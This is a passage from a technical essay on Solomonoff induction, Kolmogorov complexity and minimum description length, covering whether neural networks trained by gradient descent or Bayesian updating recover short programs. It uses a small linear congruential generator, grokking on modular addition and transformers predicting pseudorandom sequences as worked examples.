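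Six values take only 24 bits to list, far fewer than the 400 bits of the Python program that prints the generator's output. A learner that isn't given the form of the rule has to consider programs that store the first six values and then continue differently, and some of these may be just as short. The error bound still applies to this learner, and its predictions will become accurate, but it may need many more values.

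### Why the original program may not come back

The bound concerns predictions, and different programs can make the same ones. The small generator's rule is the same function as

next = 5 × (current + 7) mod 16,

because 5 × 7 = 35 leaves 3. A loop that repeats a stored list of sixteen values also prints the same sequence. None of these programs ever drops out, so more data can't change their relative shares. If one is ten bits longer than another, the ratio between their shares stays at 1 to 1,024 forever. An ideal learner can recover the generator's behaviour completely without finding out whether the original code added before it multiplied.

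Picking the single most probable program doesn't solve this problem, since the shortest program may not be the one that someone ran. Suppose a programmer produced the values with a thousand lines of clumsy code, about 320,000 bits long. This code's share is 2⁻³¹⁹⁶⁰⁰ times that of the 400-bit program, and the ratio is the same before the first output and after the billionth. The learner's best guess about the source code is almost certainly wrong, though every prediction is right. Learning the programmer's habits from other files could change the starting shares, but more outputs from this program could not.

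In both cases the recovered program behaves like the original on every input. A branch that never ran is different, because the original may behave differently later. Consider this version of the generator:

```
if date < 1 January 2030:
    next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16
else:
    next = (13 × current + 3) mod 16
```

Suppose the learner receives the date with every value, and all its data come from 2026. The plain program and the branching program agree on all these data. If the branch adds 300 bits, the branching program has 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the plain program's share of the probability, and no amount of data from before 2030 can raise that ratio. After enough data, the learner will be nearly certain that 6 will still follow 7 on 1 January 2030, but the generator will produce 14.

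The error bound still holds. The complete program, including its branch, takes about 700 bits, so the learner's total error before and after the change is at most 700 bits. The bound doesn't specify when the errors occur, and much of the error may come on the first day of 2030. A learner that keeps updating would soon adopt the new multiplier, but a network whose training ended in 2026 cannot, because its weights no longer change.

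### The shortest network that fits

Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of many programs, but a learner can instead choose the single network with the shortest description. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that this network predicts new cases well if a short program labelled the data. Their theorem covers programs in a restricted language whose variables are all non-negative whole numbers or truth values. A program can assign values, add or subtract variables, multiply by constants, compare numbers, choose between two values with a one-line "if", and repeat steps in a "for" loop. The language has no arrays, "while" loops or recursion.

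The small generator's step can be written in seven statements with five variables. The program multiplies the current value by 5 and adds 3. It then repeats a loop four times, subtracting 16 on each pass if the number is above 15. Four passes are enough because the largest possible number is 5 × 15 + 3 = 78.

Chatterjee and Sudijono translate such programs into ordinary networks without loops. Each variable has its own unit, and each simple statement becomes one or two layers. The units replace negative numbers with 0. To test whether a whole number t is above 15, for instance, the network computes

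max(t − 15, 0) − max(t − 16, 0),

which is 1 for every t above 15 and 0 otherwise. A "for" loop becomes many copies of the same layers, with a switch that disables the copies after the last step. The construction uses B + 1 copies, where B is the largest value any variable can reach, so the small generator's loop needs 79 copies even though only four do any work.

These copies hardly lengthen the network's description, because the code for describing networks can represent a repeated block by one copy and a repetition count. For a program with L statements and V variables, the description takes at most a constant times L³V² log B symbols. This description length is easier to work with than K because it allows only one kind of compression.

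The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from some distribution and that all labels are correct. The shortest network that fits them then has an error rate of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is

n = (C × L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the program.

The translated program is a network that fits the data, so the shortest fitting network can't have a longer description. The rest of the proof uses the same kind of counting argument that limits the errors of Musat's looped networks. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits all 10,000 examples with probability 0.99^10,000, about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the chance that any network with at least that error rate fits all the examples is less than one in a trillion.

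Chatterjee and Sudijono apply the theorem to a program that decides whether a number up to N is prime. The program multiplies every pair of smaller numbers and checks whether a product equals the input. Written out in full, it has L = 11, V = 9 and B = N². The shortest network that fits n random examples then has an average error rate of at most a constant times ln N / n, even though nobody designed it to detect primes.

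The constants limit how useful this guarantee is in practice. L³V² is 107,811, and for N = 1,000,000 the logarithm of B is 27.6, so an error rate of 1% requires about 300 million × C examples, even though there are only a million numbers to learn. The guarantee becomes useful for much larger N, because the number of examples required grows only with ln N. For N = 10³⁰, an error rate of 0.1% requires about 15 billion × C examples, a tiny fraction of all the numbers. By comparison, a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong about 1.4% of the time.

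Wrong labels weaken the result because the shortest network that fits all the labels has to store the mistakes too. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error rate rises above ρ. In the prime example with many data points, it is about ρ + √(Cρ ln N), for another constant C. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that the guarantee could be stronger if the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, because a short network could then describe them.

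The theorem guarantees behaviour only on inputs like the training inputs, so the learned network can still lack parts of the original program that those inputs don't use. If all the training numbers are composite, the shortest network that fits the labels always outputs 0. It is right on every new composite number but has no part that recognises primes. Chatterjee and Sudijono also say that their results don't show how closely the shortest network resembles the original program in less extreme cases. The only general method they give for finding the shortest network is to search through all possible networks, and the theorem doesn't cover gradient training.

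### From program length to volume of weights

Limits on time and memory make Solomonoff induction computable. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) studies a learner that sees a series of inputs and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. The learner initially gives equal weight to every program of exactly T bits. This still favors short programs, because a 400-bit program that ignores whatever follows it appears at the start of 2ᵀ⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the 2ᵀ possible strings, so its total weight is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰.

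The learner stops every program that uses more than a fixed amount of time or memory. The true generating program may be among those it stops. But for any program q that finishes within the limits,

total error ≤ K(q) + the total error of q's own predictions,

where K(q) is the length of the shortest program that gives q's predictions within the limits. This follows from the same argument as before, with q in place of the generating program.

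The result is only as good as the best fast program. If the labels are bits produced by applying SHA-256 a billion times and the limits allow only a million hashes, the best known program for fresh inputs assigns probability 1/2 to each possible value of a bit. The bound is then slightly more than one bit per label, which is no better than random guessing. Bushnaq observes that many real prediction problems have fast and fairly accurate solutions, but admits not knowing why. Switching to another universal machine adds the length of an interpreter, as in the invariance theorem, and requires somewhat more time and memory.

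Bushnaq then replaces the programs with the weights of a network. The learner starts with a uniform distribution over all weight settings within a fixed range, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each label. Choose any weight setting w and a small tolerance ε. Let V be the share of all settings that agree with w on every possible input, in the sense that the base-2 logarithms of their label probabilities differ by at most ε. After N labels,

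total error ≤ log₂(1/V) + Nε + the total error of w's own predictions.

The bound holds because the probability the learner gives the labels is an average over all weight settings. The settings that agree with w make up a share V of them, and each gives the labels at least 2⁻ᴺᵋ times the probability that w gives. The average is therefore at least V × 2⁻ᴺᵋ times w's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound, in which log₂(1/V) corresponds to program length.

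A network might have 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, with a function that depends on only 100 of them. If each of those 100 must be within 0.01 of the right value to keep the predictions within ε = 0.001, it has to fall in a hundredth of its range, so log₂(1/V) is 100 × log₂ 100, or about 664 bits. The other 900 weights can take any value and add no bits. With a million labels, the tolerance adds 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,664. If making the weights ten times more precise reduces ε to 0.0001, the weights take 997 bits and the tolerance 100, so the total falls to 1,097. The weight file takes 32,000 bits at ordinary precision.

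Singular learning theory studies volumes of this kind in Bayesian learning, for models where many weight settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* notes that in regular models, where no two nearby settings are equivalent, the coefficient is half the number of weights, so it can be read as a measure of the effective number of weights.

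The standard theory assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution and measures agreement by the average over that distribution. Bushnaq requires agreement on every possible input. Suppose two weight settings both agree with w on outdoor pictures of animals, but only one also agrees with w on indoor pictures. For a network trained on outdoor pictures, the standard volume includes both settings, while Bushnaq's includes only the one that agrees on both kinds of picture. Bushnaq's volume is therefore typically smaller and the bound looser, but the bound holds even if indoor pictures appear halfway through. As with the branch that starts in 2030, much of the permitted error may come right after the change, and the learner has to keep updating.

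### Are the two kinds of learner interchangeable?

Bushnaq originally hoped to prove that Bayesian learning on a recurrent network or a transformer is a form of time-limited Solomonoff induction. A comment on the earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, objects that this doesn't follow from both being Bayesian. With a finite or countable set of weight settings, any prior gives a bound, and K appears in it only if someone chooses the prior to match K. With continuous weights, the bound grows with the number of examples n. In a regular model with 100 weights, the learning coefficient is 50 and the growing term is 50 log₂ n, or about 1,000 bits for a million examples. The prior's contribution stays fixed, so as n grows the learning coefficient matters more than K.

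Finite precision limits that growth. A network with 100 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible settings, so the bound for any one of them is at most 3,200 bits. But this limit is the length of the weight file and is unrelated to short programs. Any connection to short programs has to come from how many weight settings implement each program, and Bushnaq states what is missing as two conjectures in a 2025 article.

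One conjecture is that a learner over programs predicts about as well as a learner over weights. Its bound would be the bound for weights plus the length of a program that describes the architecture and a small allowance for rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

The other conjecture, in the opposite direction, is that a learner over weights would predict about as well as any program within the limits, with an extra error of at most the program's length plus a fixed amount for building a universal machine inside the network. If both were true, replacing programs with weights would be almost like changing the programming language.

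Bushnaq doubts that the conjecture about turning programs into weights holds for networks in general. The article's definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and there is no reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs. Recurrent networks and transformers with a chain of thought are better candidates because they can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory. Bushnaq first thought this ability would be enough, but found the proof harder than expected.

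The difficulty is in the unused weights. A universal machine never reads the bits after the end of a program, so they can take any value, which gives short programs their large share of the possible bit strings. In a network, every weight normally takes part in the calculation. To keep unused weights from interfering, the construction has to set other weights to particular values, which reduces the volume of weight settings that implement the program. In Bushnaq's attempts, each bit of program kept reducing that volume by more than one bit.

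If each bit of the program took two bits to encode, a 400-bit program would have a share of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, and a million-bit program would need a million extra bits. A fixed overhead for an interpreter can't account for extra bits that grow with the program. A better construction might avoid them, and Bushnaq leaves open whether the network needs some further property. Musat's partial negative result in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* is another reason for caution.

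### What random networks compute

Experiments show that random weights favour simple functions, at least in small networks without loops. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has a truth table of 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. They estimated each function's complexity by applying a Lempel-Ziv measure to its truth table. This measure is low for strings with many repeated passages.

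With a narrow distribution of starting weights, the probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's estimated complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Sampling functions uniformly would almost always have produced one of near-maximum complexity.

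If the preference were somewhat weaker, with probability falling as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, functions of complexity 120 would together be sixteen times as likely as those of complexity 100. Mingard and colleagues could test this because networks with the tanh activation function lose part of their preference for simplicity when the starting weights are more spread out. They estimate that with a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But complex functions were so much more numerous that random draws nearly always produced one.

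The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random gives chance performance on the rest. The networks with narrow starting weights made far fewer mistakes than those with wide ones on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets. The narrow networks also typically learned a function simpler than the target, much as an ideal learner would when the data don't yet justify the longer program.

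This pattern gives only limited support to the conjecture about turning programs into weights, because part of it would appear with any short procedure for drawing functions at random. If a procedure often produces a certain function, the procedure plus a short code for the outcome is a brief description of that function, so a function with high probability can't have high Kolmogorov complexity. Filling in a truth table with fair coin flips satisfies this rule too, although it gives every table the same tiny probability. The conjecture requires the converse, that every function with a short, fast program has a large volume of weights.

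The experiment shows that simple functions appear much more often than under a fair coin, but it doesn't test the converse for each short program. A sample of 100 million draws can measure a single function's probability only down to about 10⁻⁸, while the average probability per function is 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Like the block method, the Lempel-Ziv estimate is too high for the output of a good pseudorandom generator. For tables this small, K also depends heavily on the choice of language.

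Mingard and colleagues found that more widely spread starting weights and more layers again increased the error on new images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Random networks with more widely spread weights also computed more complex functions on MNIST, measured by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. These networks are too large for anyone to compare the probabilities of individual functions, so the evidence that the same mechanism operates in them is indirect.

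All these volumes describe weights drawn at random or updated by Bayes' rule. For the seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues found that random sampling predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that gradient training reached. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses where this agreement might fail. Dmitry argues, and Lucius accepts, that gradient training doesn't simply sample from these volumes. Each step has to improve on the current weights, so a function can occupy a large volume and still be out of reach if no series of small improvements leads to it.

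## What gradient training has been seen to recover

Gradient training sometimes finds a short algorithm even though nothing in the training data describes one. Many researchers at the leading AI companies suspect that deep learning works this way in general. On their hypothesis, training is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data, with results somewhat like those Solomonoff induction would reach with unlimited time. "Program" here means a calculation built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. The hypothesis would explain why the same network can learn real image labels and generalise to new images, but can only memorise random labels, since only the real labels have a fairly short program behind them. The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from a very small task.

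### Addition on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The training data contained only questions and answers, such as "32 and 41 give 73", and nothing about how to compute the answers.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did no better than chance on pairs left out of training. Much later, in a delayed improvement called grokking, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps.

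The weights changed at the same time. At first they had little visible structure. Later, the part of the network that turns each number into a list of coordinates had arranged the 113 numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the sine and cosine of that angle for only a few frequencies.

The next layers combine the two inputs through the standard identities

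cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

These give the position of a + b on the circle without any ordinary addition of a and b. The remainder needs no extra work, because a full turn returns to the starting point. For example, 100 + 50 = 150 ends up in the same place as 37, which is the right answer. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score close to

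the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies k.

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines partly cancel.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Adding k = 40 lowers that answer's score to 0.39 out of 2, but an answer that is off by three still scores 1.91. Each further frequency makes it harder for a wrong answer to score well on all of them.

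Nanda and colleagues found the coefficients of the identities in the weights, and the network lost its accuracy when they removed the frequencies it relied on. These results are good evidence that the network uses this algorithm to compute its outputs, rather than the algorithm just being a convenient description of them.

The network's algorithm differs from the one that produced the data, however. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder. The network does neither, so it has recovered the program's behaviour on the 12,769 pairs but not the program itself. The programmer's line also works for any whole numbers, while the network has coordinates only for the numbers from 0 to 112.

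The same method would work for the small generator. Its sixteen values would sit 22.5 degrees apart around a circle, with 7 at 157.5 degrees. Multiplying that angle by 5 gives 787.5 degrees, which is two full turns plus 67.5 degrees. Adding 3 means turning another 67.5 degrees, to 135 degrees, the position of 6. A network that did this would print the right sequence forever without taking a remainder.

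Training error can't explain why the network abandoned its memorised answers, because both solutions fit the training pairs. Weight decay seems to be the main cause here, since the circular solution can fit the data with smaller weights. The QuBD estimate of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also fell at this stage in a similar network. It is unclear how far the weight-decay explanation extends beyond such small, heavily regularised networks.

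### How typical is modular addition?

A more realistic example is InceptionV1, a network that learned to classify more than a million photographs. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between its layers and found that a unit that responds to cars gets its input from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. These units build on others that respond to simpler shapes and edges. The same edge detectors contribute to many classes. This resembles a program with shared subroutines, although there is no original program for photographs to compare it with.

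Such clean results are rare. In large language models, the available methods usually explain only a small part of what the network does. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that the methods may be applied at the wrong level. They cite an experiment in which researchers applied neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running Atari games and failed to find out how it worked, though it was certainly running programs. This is a fair reply to the claim that messy weights prove there is no program, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

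Another objection is that the hypothesis has very little content, because every program computes a function and so any curve fitting could be called a search for programs. It has content only if the search covers nearly all efficient programs and favours the short ones. Fitting a polynomial does neither. Even then, some specialists in automatic programming find the hypothesis unsurprising. Programs that evolve by random variation and selection also reuse their parts, and one would expect training to find a fairly simple solution, though not the simplest. The modular addition results fit this weaker claim equally well.

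Simplicity also can't be the whole explanation, because changing the architecture or adding altered copies of the training images affects how well a network generalises. This may be partly because the invariance theorem's constant matters when data are scarce. If program lengths in two languages differ by a few thousand bits, the simplest program that explains a few thousand labels can easily be different in each language.

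Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge two gaps. First, programs are discrete but weights are continuous, so one can move gradually from one algorithm's weights to another's without passing a clear point where the program changes. Second, no one has explained how small local steps could find short programs in a reasonable time, when even the fastest known versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

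Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions computable by much narrower networks occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. They consider it an open question whether the same holds for all functions with short programs, and what the result means for practical training methods. The size of these regions can't by itself show which functions training can learn, because some functions with short programs, such as good pseudorandom functions, are practically impossible for gradient training to find.

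### Predicting number generators

Unlike with photographs, we know the exact program that produces a number generator's output. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences from linear congruential generators like the small one, with various multipliers a, increments c and moduli m. Given the beginning of a sequence, the network had to predict the next value. The test sequences used values of a and c that were absent from training, so memorizing the training sequences wasn't enough. When the modulus was fixed, transformers could predict sequences with moduli up to 2³², twice the modulus of the serious generator from the course notes. With enough capacity and variety in the training data, they could also predict sequences whose modulus was absent from training.

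Inside the networks, the researchers found that training had produced a way to split the modulus into its factors and treat each number digit by digit. The small generator shows why this helps. If we divide its values by 4 and keep only the remainders, the rule becomes

next = (current + 3) mod 4,

because 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The remainders simply count down: 3, 2, 1, 0, and then 3 again. Every factor of the modulus gives a smaller generator of this kind.

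| Divide by | Remainders | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 8 |
| 16 | the generator's own values: 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on | 16 |

In binary, the last digit repeats every two values, the last two digits every four, and the last three every eight. The first of the four digits is always the opposite of what it was eight values earlier. For example, 15 (1111) comes eight values after 7 (0111). Someone who has seen eight values can therefore continue the sequence forever without knowing that the rule multiplies by 5 and adds 3.

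For a modulus of 2³¹, this method would need more than a billion values to get every binary digit right. But the last ten binary digits repeat after 1,024 values, so a predictor can predict much of each number long before the cycle ends. In the experiments, the number of values needed for high accuracy grew more slowly than the modulus. When the modulus was unknown, the network first estimated it from the sequence and then used its prime factors to make predictions.

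An ideal solver would need far fewer values. If the modulus is a known power of 2 and the generator visits every value, neighbouring values always differ by an odd number. The subtraction that recovered the small generator's multiplier then always works, so three values determine the whole rule, even for a modulus of 2³². The transformers needed more values as the modulus grew, which suggests that they weren't solving for a and c.

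These networks recovered the behaviour of a whole family of generators through an algorithm based on digits and repetition. The weights hold that general method. The information about the particular generator is in the sequence the network is reading, so the same weights imitate a different generator when the sequence is different.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) covers generators that hide most of this pattern. A permuted congruential generator applies the same kind of rule to an internal number, its state. To produce an output, it mixes the state's bits, shifts or rotates them by an amount that depends on a few of the bits, and outputs only part of the result. In these experiments the state had 16 bits and the output had 8, so each output is compatible with 256 states on average.

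Transformers trained on a single variant of a pseudorandom number generator predicted its output almost perfectly after 128 outputs. One model trained on all the variants together reached more than 90% accuracy on each after 512. Ordinary methods for cracking generators target one type at a time, whereas this model handled several with a single set of weights.

The networks again used much more data than the problem requires in principle. The multiplier, the increment and the starting state are three 16-bit numbers, or 48 bits in total, and six outputs can carry that much information. The 128 outputs the networks used contain 1,024 bits. These generators are also much smaller than the versions in everyday use, which have states of 64 bits or more, and success with 65,536 possible states is weak evidence about a generator with 2⁶⁴.

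### Imitating Solomonoff induction

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on the outputs of random programs of every kind, rather than one family of generators, to get it to imitate Solomonoff induction. Computing the ideal learner's probability P(x) is impossible, but sampling from it is easy in principle. If the universal machine reads coin tosses as its program, a program p comes up with probability 2⁻|p|, so the output begins with x with probability P(x).

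A network that predicts such outputs with the lowest possible average log loss must make the same predictions as the ideal learner. Its weights would then encode a version of the weighted vote, which it could apply to a new sequence without further training.

This argument assumes unlimited samples, a large enough network and training that finds the best weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, in which every string is a valid program. Some of these programs never stop, so each run was ended after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Each program was also limited to 200 memory cells. They trained several architectures, each in three sizes, for 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences per step, a total of 64 million sequences.

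Larger networks generally predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Although the networks never saw the programs, their total log loss was lower than the number of bits needed to specify a tidied-up version of the program behind each sequence. This comparison is loose because the tidied-up programs weren't the shortest possible and many other programs print the same outputs.

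A simpler test used sequences generated by random rules in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of previous bits. A known algorithm computes the best possible weighted vote over all such rules, which allowed an exact comparison. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both matched the algorithm's predictions. Gradient training can therefore produce a network that behaves like a weighted vote over many programs.

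The match held for sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the sequences to 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The transformers had learned the right behaviour for the lengths they trained on, but not an algorithm that works at every length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of their networks is universal in Solomonoff's sense.

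Even a very close imitation of the ideal learner can predict the output of particular programs badly. Suppose the imitator's total log loss, averaged over the sequences that random programs print, is η bits higher than the ideal learner's. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that the imitator's extra squared error on the output of a program with complexity K can be as large as a constant times η × 2ᴷ, and that this happens for infinitely many programs.

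An imitator can copy the ideal learner everywhere except after one opening, where it guesses the next N symbols at random. If that opening has probability q under the ideal learner, the guessing adds at most qN bits to the loss on average, because the opening occurs so rarely. When q is 2⁻³⁰, the imitator can make more than ten million random guesses without this increase exceeding η = 0.01. Someone whose sequence starts with that opening gets ten million useless predictions from a system that is almost perfect on average. The 400-bit program that prints the small generator's values has a share of only 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so a low average loss doesn't guarantee good predictions of those values.

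The average case is much better. If we weight every program by its share, the extra error is at most proportional to η. The paper also bounds the error when the mixture of programs changes after training. If no program becomes more than C times as common as before, the bound is proportional to log C + Cη. This is a reason to add training data for programs that are rare in the original mixture but important to the user.

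### Choosing the programs during training

Most short random programs print something dull, so sampling them blindly wastes a lot of computation. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead use a generator network to choose and write the programs. A computer runs them, and a learner network trains to predict the bytes they print. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights, and neither trains on text, images or other natural data.

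Choosing which programs to reward is the difficult part. Cowsik and colleagues compare the direction in which a program's output would push the learner's weights with the direction in which the weights have moved since about halfway through the training so far. The reward is high for outputs that the learner can't yet predict well but that build on what it has been learning. Outputs it already predicts well hardly push the weights at all, and noise pushes them in directions unrelated to this movement. Rewarding outputs just for being hard to predict would fail, because a program can always make its output harder to predict by inserting random bytes.

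The generator network soon found programs for familiar sequences. One prints the odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9, ...) and another prints the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, ...), both modulo 256. These are two more linear congruential generators, the first with a = 1 and c = 2 and the second with a = 3 and c = 0. Programs for the powers of 3 first appeared by round 256 of training, and programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find a program for either sequence. Cowsik and colleagues found none for either among 164 million random programs.

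The learner network became better at predicting text, images, speech and melodies it had never trained on, and the improvement followed a regular curve as computation grew. A learner trained on a fixed distribution of random programs improved much more slowly. The self-play learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. After enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed strings, looked up paired items and simulated a stack, a simple form of memory. When adding numbers, it began to get the lower four binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper four after eight.

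The models are small, with fewer than 25 million weights. Cowsik and colleagues used natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had a limited influence. For text and code, training on sentences from random artificial grammars worked better than self-play. Cowsik and colleagues haven't yet looked inside the learner to see whether the sequences the generator discovered are the reason it predicts natural data better.

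Ebtekar and colleagues point out that their argument about learning without a prior preference applies to both projects. When a network does well on inputs unlike its training data, its architecture and training method must already favour the right kind of function. Training on random programs therefore doesn't remove the need to explain that preference.

### Putting description length into the loss

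A more direct approach is to make the training loss measure the length of the program. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, start from the MDL rule and minimise

−log₂ α(w) − log₂ P(labels | inputs, w),

where α(w) is a probability assigned to the weights w before training. The first term is the length of the weights in a code based on α, and the second is the usual loss. The choice of α determines what counts as simple. For the total to match the best description based on K, up to a constant, every computable function f needs at least one set of weights whose code length is within a constant of K(f).

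A single transformer of fixed size can't compute every function, so Shaw and colleagues prove the result for a series of ever larger ones. They set most of the weights so that the transformer acts as an interpreter for a universal machine. They put the program in a list of adjustable entries before the input, much like a prompt. The number of layers limits how long the program can run, and the number of entries limits its length and memory. Weights that hold a program z of |z| bits get probability 2^(−|z|), so their code length is |z| bits.

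This version doesn't work for gradient training because it rules out all weights that don't spell out a program exactly. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a smoother one, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The penalty on a weight is the divergence of its distribution from a prior shared by a group of weights. The prior is a mixture of bell curves, and training also adjusts its shape.

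Suppose the prior for the program entries has two narrow peaks of equal size, one for 0 and one for 1. Fixing an entry at one of the peaks takes one bit. An entry beyond the end of the program can keep the prior's own distribution, which needs no bits. If there is room for 10,000 bits and the program has 400, the entries take 400 bits in total. The interpreter adds a fixed amount, which doesn't grow with the number of layers because all layers share the same weights.

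Bushnaq's attempted proof got stuck on unused weights because keeping them from interfering took up extra volume. Shaw and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the architecture and the prior so that unused weights add nothing to the description length. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that the same holds in an ordinary network with an ordinary distribution of weights.

The theorem also concerns only the lowest possible value of the loss. Shaw and colleagues used parity to test whether training reaches that value. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose weights they had set by hand to solve the task, and tested all of them on inputs unlike those in training to see whether the solution extended to greater lengths.

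| Starting weights | Training loss | Length of weights (bits) | Length of training labels (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the networks that started from random weights had learned almost nothing that worked at other lengths. The optimiser never found the hand-built solution, even though that solution is more than 3,000 times shorter under the new loss than the one training found, so the loss was not at fault.

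To find out why, Shaw and colleagues studied a simpler network that only had to copy its input. Training from random weights again ended far from the hand-built solution. The prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. With a single broad peak, giving any weight a precise value adds a lot to the loss. They suggest that other training procedures, or other losses of this kind, might prevent the collapse. The evidence so far comes from one small task and one version of the loss, but it shows that gradient training can miss a short program even when that program has a much lower loss.

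### When the correct program doesn't minimise the usual loss

With the usual loss, the exactly correct program may not be the best solution. For example, each string might consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The program that generates these strings tosses a fair coin after each a to decide whether to write another. A perfect network would assign probability 1/2 to another a until the first b appears, and would then count off the right number of b's.

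Suppose the training strings contain 100 coin tosses, and 55 of them gave another a. The perfect network, which uses a probability of 1/2, needs 100 bits to encode these choices. A network that uses 0.55 needs only 99.3 bits, so ordinary training moves away from the correct value. Under the MDL rule, 1/2 is still better, because 0.55 takes several more bits to write down, which is more than the 0.7 bits it saves.

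A more serious mistake can also lower the ordinary training loss. A network that never allows more a's than the longest training string contained will encode that string in slightly fewer bits. But it will give zero probability to every longer string, and the generator will eventually produce some. Imposing this limit makes the network's description longer, which counts against it under the MDL rule.

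In 2022, Nur Lan and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to minimise description length on tasks of this kind. They used an evolutionary search rather than gradients. The search randomly changed the units, connections and weights, and kept the networks with the shortest total description. It found networks that count correctly, and some were small and transparent enough for the researchers to prove them correct for strings of any length.

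This agrees with the tests in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, where a penalty on description length tended to preserve perfect networks. In these small cases, a loss that includes this penalty is lowest at or near the exact program. But adding a unit or replacing 0.55 with 1/2 changes the description length in a jump, so the loss has no slope for gradient training to follow. An evolutionary search can make such jumps, but it has to try them one at a time, which is feasible for a network with a few dozen connections but far too slow for one with billions.

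## Why a short program can be infeasible to find

Evolutionary search and gradient training can each miss a short program that another method would find. For some data, every fast method misses the short program. No method, however slow, can compute K(x) for every string, because such a method could be used to write a program that prints a string whose complexity exceeds the program's own length, which contradicts the definition of K.

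Uncomputability is the mildest of these obstacles for a learner. It means that no general procedure can certify a program as the shortest, but a learner doesn't need the shortest program to predict well. A 450-bit program for the small generator's values predicts them just as well as a 400-bit one. *The program is still there* (2026) similarly argues that a short program can't reproduce an unseen continuation by accident, whether or not a shorter one exists.

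A limit on running time makes the shortest program computable in principle. But there are more than 2⁴⁰⁰ programs of 400 bits or fewer, and a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about 10⁹⁵ years to try them all. The small generator didn't require such a search because a little algebra gave the rule directly. Cryptography depends on the existence of generators with no such shortcut.

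### A generator with a secret key

A block cipher scrambles a block of bits using a secret key. Encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the same key turns the cipher into a number generator. According to Finzi and colleagues, the machine-learning library Jax makes its random numbers this way.

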